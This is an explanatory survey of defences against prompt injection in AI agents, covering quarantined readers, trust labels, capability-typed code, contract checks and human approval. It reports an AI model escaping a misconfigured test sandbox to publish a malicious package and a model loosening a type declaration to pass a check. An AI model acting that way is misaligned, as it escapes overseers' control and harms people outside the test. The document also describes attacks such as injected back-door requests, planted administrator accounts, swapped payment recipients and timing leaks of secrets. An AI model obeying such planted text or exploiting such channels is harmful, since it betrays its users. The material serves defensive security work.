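A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug described in a public issue wants the agent to act on a stranger's words. The stranger may explain what goes wrong, how to reproduce it and what the program should do instead, but may also ask the agent to add a back door.

Jacob and colleagues tried to separate the two with short answers:

1. A quarantined agent reads the issue and investigates a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, an estimate of the size of the fix, and a list of suspicious regions. Each region consists of a file number, a role from a fixed list, and the first and last line.
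2. A planner that hasn't read the issue inspects a clean copy of the code and writes three possible repair plans.
3. A quarantined judge that has read the issue compares the plans and returns the number of the best one.
4. The main agent receives the regions and the chosen plan, and repairs another clean copy.

On 180 real bugs, an undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 68.3% and created an unwanted file in response to 98.9% of injections. The defended agent never created the file, but fixed only 45.0% of the bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the lower fix rate to the explanations in the issues, which don't fit into categories and line numbers.

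Even these restricted answers give an attacker a lot of influence. In a project with 1,024 files of up to 1,024 lines each, one region can carry up to 33 bits (10 for the file, 3 for the role and 20 for the two line numbers), and the list can contain several regions. The protection comes mostly from what the numbers mean, since they can identify a place in the code but can't specify what the main agent should write there. An attacker could still use a false report to direct the agent to a working password check and classify it as faulty logic. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection.

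### Forbid, endorse or ask?

If a task requires following instructions in the data, a developer can refuse it, let the user endorse the data, or have a person approve the resulting actions.

The argument for forbidding these tasks is that software can't reliably separate the instructions the user wanted from those an attacker added. *Trident* makes this point about requests such as "Do what Jane's email says", where nothing in the request distinguishes one instruction in the email from another. Baya forbids such tasks altogether. Refusing them does little harm in a product whose users rarely need them, as the WebArena analysis suggests for many web tasks, but it would remove much of the reason for having a coding or email assistant. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents have to revise their plans as they work. A coding agent may find that a service has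 moved to a new address, or that its first repair fails the tests, and a fixed plan would then fail even without an attacker.

Endorsement works best when the user can vouch for the source. If only the user can write to a to-do list, the list can have the label T, and the request "Do what my to-do list says" then relies on trusted data. The label is wrong if colleagues can add items or if another program copies them from incoming mail. A user can also endorse an untrusted list after reading it, but may overlook a malicious item. A public bug report is a poor candidate for endorsement because it may be long and technical, and anyone may have written it.

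Asking about each action gives the user a specific decision, such as whether to send this message to this address. On ReplanInject, no attack succeeded against Trident or FIDES if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of Trident's runs and about 6% of FIDES's. Most of Trident's failures came from tasks where the content determined the actions, so the attacker's request looked like part of the task. Approval is a weaker safeguard if nothing else limits the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the FIDES planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, and from then on the user's judgement was the only check. Trident refuses some actions even if the user would approve them, such as a payment to an account that isn't on file.

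For bug fixing, the developer can reduce the number of decisions by having the agent work on a disposable copy of the code, with no passwords and no network access. The agent can then read the whole issue and edit freely, because nothing it does affects anyone until the patch leaves the copy. A person then reviews one patch, and the agent keeps the explanations that Jacob and colleagues' design had to discard. The reviewer still has to notice a malicious change, which may be harder than noticing a strange payment.

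## What does typed effect discipline cost developers, users and models?

Checking effects and labels rules out some tasks and makes others more work. Models have to write programs that a compiler accepts, developers have to declare what each operation does and what data it may use, and users have to decide cases the rules leave open. Researchers have measured the burden on models directly. Most evidence about developers comes from ordinary programming, and most evidence about users comes from agents that ask permission without tracking labels.

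### Can models write code that passes the checks?

A model that uses TACIT has to write Scala with capture checking, which is rare in models' training code. Odersky and colleagues tested whether this makes agents less capable by comparing TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks, neither of which involves an attacker. τ²-bench simulates conversations with customers of an airline and a shop, in which the agent changes bookings or arranges returns. Three models attempted each task ten times with each interface. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 software issues from GitHub, and one model tried to fix them using the coding agent OpenCode.

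The last two columns show how often a program needed a retry because of a compilation error, and how many retries those programs took on average.

| Test | Model | Solved with tool calls | Solved with TACIT | Programs needing a retry | Retries per such program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 1.58% | 1.36 |
| Airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.43% | 1.26 |
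| Airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 7.93% | 1.39 |
| Retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% | 0.32% | 1.22 |
| Retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% | 0.33% | 1.06 |
| Retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% | 1.57% | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

All three models did slightly better with TACIT on τ²-bench. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to structured results, which replace raw JSON text, and to the compiler's error messages. But agents with TACIT also wrote programs that could combine several operations, while agents without it issued individual calls, and this difference may explain some of the improvement. A comparison with programs in an untyped language would show how much the types contributed.

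On SWE-bench Lite, the agent fixed 125 issues with TACIT and 130 without it, a difference too small to mean much. Odersky and colleagues suggest that coding relies more on shell commands, which are less natural to express through TACIT's library.

Retries were rare and usually short. The recurring errors included mishandling values that might be null and forgetting to escape dollar signs in text, which have nothing to do with capabilities. Compiling a program takes less than a second once the compiler has warmed up, so the extra call to the model takes up most of the time a retry adds.

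In the published interface for τ²-bench, the airline and retail operations require no capabilities and return ordinary, unwrapped data. The result therefore shows that models can write typed Scala, but not that they can complete tasks involving data they aren't allowed to read. AgentDojo tests that more directly, and there TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in most comparisons.

The tests also leave out the strongest models, which would probably write Scala at least as well, but nobody has measured whether they would still do better with it than with ordinary tool calls. Neither benchmark covers sessions that last for hours or days, in which an agent would have to request access again each time a block of code ended. The only retry figures come from customer service tasks, where the programs are simpler than in most software projects.

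### What developers have to write and decide

TACIT's shared code, which includes the capability library and the wrapper for protected data, is about 1,000 lines of Scala. Each new domain also needs its own interface. The airline and retail interfaces are a few hundred lines each, about as long as the JSON tool descriptions they replace. Odersky and colleagues expect agents to help write these interfaces and a person to review them before use.

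Line counts understate the work, because a short declaration can depend on a difficult judgement. TACIT's travel interface for AgentDojo returns hotel reviews wrapped, but returns hotel addresses and prices as ordinary data. That is reasonable if only the travel service can edit addresses. If hotels can edit their own, an attacker who runs a hotel could put an injection in the address field, and the planner would read it.

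Developers have to make similar decisions about operations. For a browser agent, Kolluri and colleagues classified seven of 12 tools as consequential, including clicking and typing, and five as harmless, including scrolling and hovering. They considered this safe for sites like Reddit and GitLab because they assumed attackers can't change what the harmless tools do. A developer would have to recheck that assumption for another site. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

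The tools are also unfinished. Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, but the tracking is still experimental. According to Scala's *experimental* documentation page, production code should not rely on experimental features, because they may change. According to NewReleases' *github scala/scala3 3.8.3*, that version added safe mode and renamed a basic part of the notation. The next long-term version, which Mazur announced in *Scala 3.9 LTS released!* (2026), made one new language feature stable, but not capture checking. A company that adopts TACIT now should expect to revise its interfaces as the language changes.

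### What earlier effect systems cost programmers

Java's checked exceptions show how effect declarations spread. If a method starts to throw a new checked exception, every method that calls it must catch the exception or declare it too, and so must the callers of any method that declares it. A programmer can stop the chain by catching the exception and doing nothing, which satisfies the compiler but hides the error.

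In *Capturing Types* (2023), Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and colleagues note that critics often find checked exceptions verbose and rigid. They think the main obstacle to wider use of effect systems has been effect polymorphism. Programmers who want to avoid duplicating code have to add effect variables to a great many signatures, because in an object-oriented language almost every method can receive an object whose methods have effects. This explanation comes from designers who were proposing an alternative, and they don't support it with a study of programmers.

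Their alternative treats effects as capabilities, which shortens the signatures. Here is `map` in both styles:

```
def map[B, E](f: A -> B eff E): List[B] eff E
def map[B](f: A => B): List[B]
```

The second version doesn't need the effect variable `E`, because `=>` means that the function may use any capability. Scala's `map` had the same signature before capture checking, so code that calls it can stay the same.

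*What's in the Box* tested this by adapting much of Scala's standard library, including all of its collections. The work changed about 3% of the lines, or roughly 4.5% excluding comments and blank lines. About 87% of classes and 88% of methods kept their existing signatures. Just over half of the changed signatures needed only a mark to show that a value may use any capability.

This is in large part because the compiler can usually infer capture sets inside a function. Only 53 of 4,583 local variables needed an explicit one. Programmers have to write annotations mostly where one part of a program meets another.

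The adaptation also needed 30 unsafe overrides, in which the programmer told the compiler to accept something it couldn't verify. At least one leaves a known gap, because an older reference can have a capture set that is too small after a program joins two iterators. If the checker were used as a security boundary, someone would have to review each override by hand. The checker's designers did the adaptation themselves, and they counted changed lines but didn't report how long it took. Developers new to the system would probably find it harder.

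A compiler can infer that a function sends mail, but it can't decide policy, such as whether a stranger should be able to influence the message. Someone still has to write the declarations that matter for security.

Verbosity should matter less if models write the code, since developers are spared the tedium of adding annotations. Judging by the τ²-bench figures, a model can usually correct a type error in one or two attempts. People still have to understand the policy, though, and short declarations are easier to review. A model might also fix an error by loosening the declaration that caused it, so the limits on an agent's code should be in files that the agent can't change.

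### Why people approve without reading

When an action fails a check, the software can refuse it or ask the user. Refusing makes the agent less useful, so developers have a reason to have the software ask instead, and users then get more questions under a stricter rule. Many agents without labels already ask before they run commands or change files.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. A better test would include dangerous commands and count how many users reject them.

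Hyrax, a secondary source, reports that participants in an Anthropic test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this comparison to justify making the classifier the default for many users, so it had an interest in the result. Still, if the figures are right, a defence that relies on people to catch attacks will miss most of them, especially late in a long session.

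Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more for them to disagree with. Either way, an occasional question about a whole task may get more attention than frequent questions about single commands.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

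*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Some coding agents let users turn a single approval into permission for the rest of the session or longer, so a tired user may approve many future actions at once.

### Measuring autonomy

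Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels can reduce the number of approvals, and that earlier evaluations overlooked this benefit. Those evaluations compared a defended agent working without human help with an undefended agent that could take any action, and FIDES completed fewer tasks. In practice, a cautious user of an undefended agent would have to approve every consequential action, while an agent with labels only has to ask about actions that break a rule.

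They propose two measures. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of times the agent has to ask a person. If there are n tasks and the agent's run on task i is τᵢ, then:

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the sum of v(τᵢ) over the tasks that the agent completes.
- **TCR@k**, the task completion rate with at most k requests, is the number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k, divided by n.

TCR@0 covers tasks that the agent completes alone, while TCR@∞ allows any number of requests.

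Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving its planner the labels and the rules, which helps it avoid unnecessary requests. When the planner needs to read hidden text, it can either ask the user to endorse the text or open it without asking. If it opens the text without asking, any consequential action after that needs approval.

Asking for endorsement only helps if consequential actions will follow. In one run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The planner determined that it only had to display information, so it opened the text and finished the task without asking for endorsement.

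Prudentia gets this behaviour from instructions and examples given to the model, plus a planning tool. It enforces the rules with the same software as FIDES, so a bad plan can cause extra requests or a failed task but can't bypass a check.

The researchers ran four agents on AgentDojo's tasks without attacks, five times each. The basic agent asks about every consequential action, and the others ask only when a label check fails or the planner wants an endorsement. Each cell shows the average number of requests across completed tasks, then the share of tasks completed when requests were unlimited.

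| Model | Basic loop | Basic loop with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (72.2%) | 39.4 (72.2%) | 7.8 (56.3%) | 23.8 (61.4%) |
| o3-mini | 48.2 (62.5%) | 32.4 (62.5%) | 18.8 (64.3%) | 16.4 (69.8%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (70.1%) | 34.6 (70.1%) | 36.8 (75.7%) | 19.2 (73.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (72.3%) | 40.4 (72.3%) | 41.3 (78.9%) | 7.3 (80.0%) |

Labels alone removed 22% to 34% of requests without changing how many tasks the agent completed. Prudentia removed far more with GPT-5, making about one request for every 11 tasks it completed, while the basic agent made about three for every four. With at most one request per task, Prudentia completed 79.5% of tasks and the basic agent 63.2%.

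The exception is GPT-4o, with which Prudentia asked for approval three times as often as FIDES, although it also completed more tasks. FIDES's low number is partly misleading because the load leaves out failed tasks, so failing on tasks that would have required approval lowers an agent's load.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. The basic agent averaged about three to four approvals per task on GitLab and one to two on Reddit. Prudentia needed none, blocked every attack, and completed at least as many tasks. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to choose an action. The results show how well labels can work on tasks of this kind, but WASP doesn't measure how common such tasks are.

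Prudentia saves human attention partly by using more computing. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost between 3.9 and 6.3 US cents, depending on the domain. That was about twice as much as with FIDES and four to ten times as much as with the basic loop with labels. With o4-mini, Prudentia took about twice as many turns as the basic loop. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs and didn't record how long the tasks took. Avoiding an interruption is probably worth a few cents, but may not be for a company running millions of tasks.

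No people took part in the experiments. The researchers assumed that users would approve every request in a successful run without attacks, and would stop any harmful action that an injection caused. The results therefore show how often an agent would ask users, but not how well users would decide. Every request also counts equally, although endorsing a long email takes more care than approving one short message. Anthropic's reported decline from 17% to 5% suggests that fewer prompts might lead to better decisions, but nobody has tested this with an agent like Prudentia.

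### Adding a calendar tool to the email agent

Suppose a developer wants the Project X agent to book meetings as well. The user asks it to send the summary to the manager and invite the manager to a meeting on Friday at 10, with the summary in the description. The program gets one more line:

```
report(request, manager, start, end) =
  let emails  = Mail.read("Project X")
  let summary = Model.infer(request, emails)
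  Mail.send(manager, summary)
  Calendar.add("Project X", start, end, summary, [manager])
```

The new operation takes a title, a start time, an end time, a description and a list of participants. A cautious signature would be:

```
Calendar.add : (Text@U, Time@T, Time@T, Text@U, List Address@T) → Event@T    pc ⊑ T
```

It contains seven labels: five for the arguments, one for the result and one for the point of control. The table lists these and the other decisions the developer must make.

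| Item | Choice in this example | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Five arguments and an `Event` | What the calendar service accepts and returns |
| Control | T | Whether an email may determine if the agent creates an event |
| Title and description | U | Whether a stranger's words may appear in the calendar |
| Start and end | T | Whether an email may set the time |
| Participants | T | Whether an email may choose who receives an invitation |
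| Result | T, or U if any input is U | Whether the planner may read the new event |
| Permitted readers | Everyone invited must be allowed to read the description | Who may learn what the emails contain |
| Effect types | Add `Calendar.add` to `report` but not to `summarise` | Which functions may create events |
| Handlers | One clause each for production, dry runs and approval | What happens in a test, and whether a failed check leads to refusal or a question |
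| Access | Only the production handler has the calendar password | Whether any code can reach the calendar another way |

Writing the declarations is quick. In TACIT's AgentDojo interface, the operation that creates an event and the types it needs take about a dozen lines, excluding the code that contacts the service. Choosing the effect labels and checking how the service behaves will probably take longer. For example, many calendar services email an invitation to each participant, so a function that can request `Calendar.add` can send text to other people even if its effect type leaves out `Mail.send`.

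The request for a meeting on Friday passes the check without a prompt to the user, because the user supplied the time and the participant, and the operation accepts an untrusted description. If the user instead asks the agent to take the time from the emails, the start time is untrusted (U) and the check fails. The developer can have the handler ask the user each time. The developer can also change the label to accept U, but that would let a stranger move the meeting.

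Suppose the agent books 20 meetings a week. Every description comes from emails, and five of the meetings also take their times from emails. The signature above would produce five approval requests a week, or none if it accepted untrusted times. A single setting for the whole tool, as in Microsoft Agent Framework, would spare the developer most of the labels. But if that setting refused untrusted data and sent each refusal to the user, the user would have to approve all 20 meetings.

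The developer could also split the operation in two. `Calendar.remind` would add a private entry with fixed text and no participants, and could accept untrusted control because a false reminder does little harm. `Calendar.invite` would keep the stricter rules. This takes a second signature and another set of handler clauses, but the agent could then add a reminder without asking the user whenever an email mentions a deadline.

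## What can an attacker still do when every check passes?

An attacker can do harm without breaking any rule. The rules may permit a harmful action, a label may be wrong, an effect may happen that no check covers, or the attacker may learn something private just by watching the agent.

| Cause | Project X example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in a permitted action | The manager receives a false summary. | Rules about the content, or a warning to the reader |
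| A wrong label | The agent takes the manager's address from a page that a stranger can edit. | Labels based on who can edit each source |
| An effect outside the checked operations | A tool that formats the summary also uploads it to a website. | A sandbox around the tool |
| A leak through the agent's behaviour | An outsider learns something private from whether, or when, a message arrives. | Visible behaviour that doesn't depend on private data |

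### Harmful content in a permitted action

*APEX* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, divides successful attacks on a task q into three groups that don't overlap:

E_adv = A_auth ∪ A_infl ∪ U_q

- **Unauthorised effects (A_auth).** The agent takes an action, or uses an argument, that the task doesn't permit. Forwarding private mail and sending the summary to the stranger both belong here.
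- **Unauthorised influence (A_infl).** The task permits the action but not the use of some information that shaped it. For example, a user asks for a login script, and a planted line in a coding guide leads the agent to add an extra administrator account.
- **Harm within the authorisation (U_q).** The task permits both the action and the use of the information, but the result is still harmful. The false summary belongs here, because the user asked for text based on the emails.

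APEX isn't designed to stop the third group. That would require a rule about the content of the task, for example that the summary must mention every delay reported in the emails.

A more general remedy is to warn the reader. Costa and colleagues point out that FIDES keeps the label U on untrusted text in the agent's final answer, so an application can display the label or block the text. Blocking all untrusted text would block the Project X summary too. If the mail program displays the label instead, the manager can read the summary with caution.

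A false summary can also direct the manager to a malicious website, so links need more than a warning. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues treated an untrusted link in an outgoing email as a possible leak. Their policy still allowed the email if the decision to send it was trusted, as it is when FIDES handles the Project X task. A developer could remove untrusted links from every summary, but this would also remove useful ones.

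### How APEX checks an action

Before the agent reads any outside data, a model turns the user's request into a contract. The contract is a graph that lists the permitted actions and how the agent may obtain each argument. Suppose the agent proposes an action a with a set of arguments K, where argument k has the value vₖ. The proposal passes the first check if the contract contains an action c such that

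a = a_c, K ⊆ K_c and vₖ ∈ Jₖ for every k in K

Here K_c is the set of arguments that the contract covers, and Jₖ is the set of values it permits for argument k.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The notice raises the rent by €100, and the same file contains an injected instruction to pay a different recipient. The contract takes the increase from the notice but the recipient from the existing payment, so APEX accepts the new amount and rejects the new recipient. It then restores the original recipient and completes the payment. TraceGrant failed on a similar task because its contract omitted the recipient, an optional argument. APEX prevents that mistake with the condition K ⊆ K_c, under which it rejects any argument missing from the contract.

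The first check can't catch the extra administrator account because the contract permits any code that implements the login, and a script with one more account still does. APEX therefore replaces some pieces of untrusted text with random tokens before the agent reads them. Here it replaced the username and password in the planted line. The tokens then appeared in the agent's script, so APEX refused to save the file and had a fresh agent write it again. APEX uses tokens only where the real task doesn't need the original text.

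The researchers tested APEX on six benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both the agent and the model behind the defence.

| Benchmark | Location of the injection | Attacks | Success without defence | Success with APEX | Tasks completed under attack, without and with APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Data from tools | 629 | 17.01% | 0% | 73.77%, 80.29% |
| Agent Security Bench | Data from tools | 2,040 | 59.80% | 0% | 71.23%, 85.05% |
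| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 1,348 | 36.20% | 0% | 41.25%, 75.52% |
| MSB | Tool descriptions and results | 622 | 48.71% | 0% | 90.60%, 96.39% |
| SkillInject | Instruction files for the agent | 180 | 28.89% | 0.56% | 83.33%, 78.89% |
| SCR-Bench | Combinations of instruction files | 667 | 86.21% | 0% | 91.45%, 99.85% |

The MCPTox result is notable because FIDES trusts tool descriptions, so its guarantee does not cover such attacks. In a further test, GPT-5.4 rewrote attacks in response to each defence. None of the rewritten attacks succeeded against APEX on the five benchmarks used for this test, although each attack was rewritten for only a few rounds.

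Only one of 5,486 attacks succeeded, and it is a clear case of U_q. The user had asked for a report on economic data, and an instruction file contained a planted rule to describe one country more favourably than its competitors. The agent wrote the report in the right place with permitted tools. APEX couldn't replace the countries' names with tokens because the report needed them.

The near-zero rates are good evidence that APEX stops unauthorised actions, but much weaker evidence that it stops false content, because most of the attacks were requests for an action the user didn't want. In Gong and colleagues' tests, injected requests for wrong but plausible answers worked much more often than unrelated requests.

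### One wrong label is enough

Suppose the user writes "my manager" without giving an address, and the agent looks up the address on a shared page of project contacts. The developer labeled the page T because only employees could edit it. A colleague has since let some outside partners edit it, and one of them, the stranger, has replaced the manager's address.

| Line | Result with the developer's label | Result with the correct label |
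|---|---|---|
| `contacts = Docs.read("Project contacts")` | T | U |
| `manager = find_address(contacts)` | T | U |
| `Mail.send(manager, summary)` | Accepted | Rejected |

With the developer's label, the compiler applies every rule correctly, but the summary still goes to the stranger. The program satisfies noninterference, which stops untrusted inputs from changing the recipient, because the contacts page is a trusted input under the formal definition here.

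A more detailed label would help. Costa and colleagues describe integrity labels that list everyone who could have written the data. Data combined from two sources gets the union of their lists. `Mail.send` could then require that only the user and other employees appear in the recipient's label. If the software builds the list from the page's actual permissions, adding the partners changes the label automatically. The list also has to include people who once had access, because their edits may remain.

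Tools can lose labels too. In FIDES, the result of calling a tool f gets the label

ℓ_result = ℓ_call ⊔ (labels of the arguments) ⊔ (labels of everything in R(f))

where R(f) is the set of stored data that the tool may read. If the declaration for `Mail.read` leaves the mailbox out of R(f), a trusted request for emails produces T ⊔ T = T, and the stranger's email becomes trusted.

The agent can also save an untrusted summary in the user's notes on Monday, then read those notes on Tuesday as the user's own trusted file. FIDES's rules prevent this by updating the label of anything a tool writes, but only if the file system keeps the label. If it can't, the developer should treat every file the agent has written as untrusted.

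Text that the user pastes into a request is harder to label. If the user pastes the stranger's email into the chat and asks for a reply, FIDES by default labels the whole message T. APEX also trusts the request, so an instruction in the pasted email could influence the contract. The application could provide a separate box for pasted material and label its contents U, but users may not always use it.

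Costa and colleagues say a system could change a document's label from U (untrusted) to T (trusted) after a classifier finds no injection, but they warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantee. A classifier that missed 1% of injections would pass about ten of every thousand injected documents, and the software would then treat those ten as trusted.

### Effects outside the language

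A compiler can work out the effects of code written in its own language, but for outside tools it has to rely on what a developer has declared. Tan and colleagues collected reports of tools and agents that did more than their users expected. In one, an option in the coding tool aider meant to show proposed changes also modified the files. In another, a Codex agent with a read-only review task called an image generator, which saved a picture outside the repository, so checking only the repository's files would have missed the write.

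Shell commands create a large gap of this kind. When a TACIT program starts an external command, the Scala compiler can't check what the command does, so the only remaining protection is the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and the build tool `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. The sandbox is especially important for `sbt`, which runs code from the project's build files. An attacker who can edit those files can add code that hasn't gone through TACIT's compiler checks.

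Libraries can leave similar gaps. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that stores earlier results in a variable the compiler doesn't track. A developer may mark the cache as safe after checking that other code can't observe the stored results. If the developer made the same promise about a component that also wrote its inputs to a public log, a function inside `map` could use that component to reveal a secret. Someone has to review such promises by hand or prove them separately.

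### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox limits which files, system functions and network addresses a process can use, whatever language its code is written in. If the tool that formats the summary runs in a sandbox without network access, it can't upload the text, even if a developer wrongly declared the tool free of effects. A sandbox is also a second barrier if an attacker exploits a bug in the language's runtime.

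This protection depends on correct configuration. Tan and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test by Anthropic in which the testers told the model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake let it get online. It uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software, and the package affected people outside the test.

Even a correctly configured sandbox can't replace labels or capabilities. Odersky and colleagues consider an agent that may read a private file and contact its cloud model. A sandbox permits both operations, so it doesn't stop the agent from sending the file's contents to the model. In the Project X task, messages to the manager and the stranger go through the same mail server, so a sandbox that controls only network connections has to allow both or block both. One that also examined recipients would still need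 labels to tell whether an address came from the user or from an email.

### Leaks through choices and timing

An agent can reveal private data without sending any of it. Suppose the user asks it to check private notes and, if they mention a delay, send a supplier the fixed message "Please confirm the delivery date." The message contains nothing private, but a supplier who knows about the arrangement learns from receiving it that the notes mention a delay.

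FIDES doesn't prevent this, because explicit secrecy ignores the choices that lead to an action. If the agent sent the message whatever the notes contained, sending it would reveal nothing about them. Always acting is fine for a harmless request but not for a payment. Otherwise, the developer could have the agent ask the user before taking any visible action that depends on private data. The user would then have to consider what the action reveals as well as what it does.

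Timing can leak information even if the agent always takes the same actions. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a TACIT program could reveal one bit of a secret by taking longer inside `map` for some values than for others. The model that wrote the program never receives the secret, but it may be able to measure how long the result took.

One bit is seldom useful, but a hostile model can submit many programs. A 40-character key with eight bits per character has 320 bits, so 320 reliable measurements could reveal all of it. Real measurements would be noisier and might need repeating. The software could return every result after the same fixed delay, but this would slow every program to the speed of the slowest. Limiting how many programs may process a particular secret would slow programs less, but would only reduce the leak.

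Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and the size of network packets from their guarantee. An observer who can't read an encrypted message may still be able to tell from its size whether the summary was long or short. Padding messages to a standard size would hide this.

### What each system has to trust

TACIT, FIDES and ETAS protect different things, so each depends on different people and software. The table lists the main requirements for their guarantees to hold.

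| Component | TACIT | FIDES | ETAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | None, because it may be hostile | Isn't malicious itself, though injected text may mislead it | None, because it may return any value of the declared type |
| Second model | Receives secrets and must not keep or share them | Isn't malicious, though its answers may be wrong | Not part of the design |
| Compiler or interpreter | The Scala compiler and runtime enforce the restrictions | The agent loop tracks labels and checks every call | The compiler and interpreter enforce effect bounds and ordering rules |
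| Tool code | The library and any code marked safe behave as promised | Tools report everything they read and write | The host's operations have no undeclared effects |
| Labels | The administrator has marked all secret files as protected | Every source has the right integrity label and list of readers | No integrity labels |
| Policy | The permitted folders, hosts and commands are safe | The rules cover every consequential action and the right arguments | The rules and the host's argument checks match what the developer intended |
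| User | May be hostile without causing a leak to the cloud model | Writes trustworthy requests and doesn't paste in injections | Judges approval requests correctly |

The entry for TACIT's main model applies only to secrets, since a hostile model can still misuse any capability it has.

Each proof about these systems shows that a property holds under certain assumptions. If an assumption fails, the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the system in use.

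Tan and colleagues proved their theorems about Core ETAS, a small mathematical language. Core ETAS models an action by the host as a single step that either returns a result or fails, so it cannot represent an undeclared extra effect. The working compiler and interpreter are separate programs written in Rust, and a bug in them could skip a check that the core language always makes. Tan and colleagues also distinguish the full language design from what their prototype supports, so a user would have to find out which guarantees the prototype enforces.

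The analysis of FIDES assumes that the language model always gives the same output for the same input, but most deployed models generate text partly at random. TACIT still lacks a proof that covers safe mode.

The proof for APEX assumes that the contract permits only what the user authorised, that the records of tool calls are accurate, and that the model behind the defence picks the right value when several could fit. Developers can test the software that keeps the records, but the contract and the choice of values depend on how a model interprets ordinary language. When the researchers replaced that model with GLM-5.2, the attack success rate rose from 0.56% to 2.78% on SkillInject and from zero to 1.20% on SCR-Bench.

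The assumptions also have to remain true after deployment. When the colleague gave outside partners access to the contacts page, the program didn't change, so nobody had a reason to recompile it. Recompiling wouldn't have helped unless someone had also corrected the page's label.
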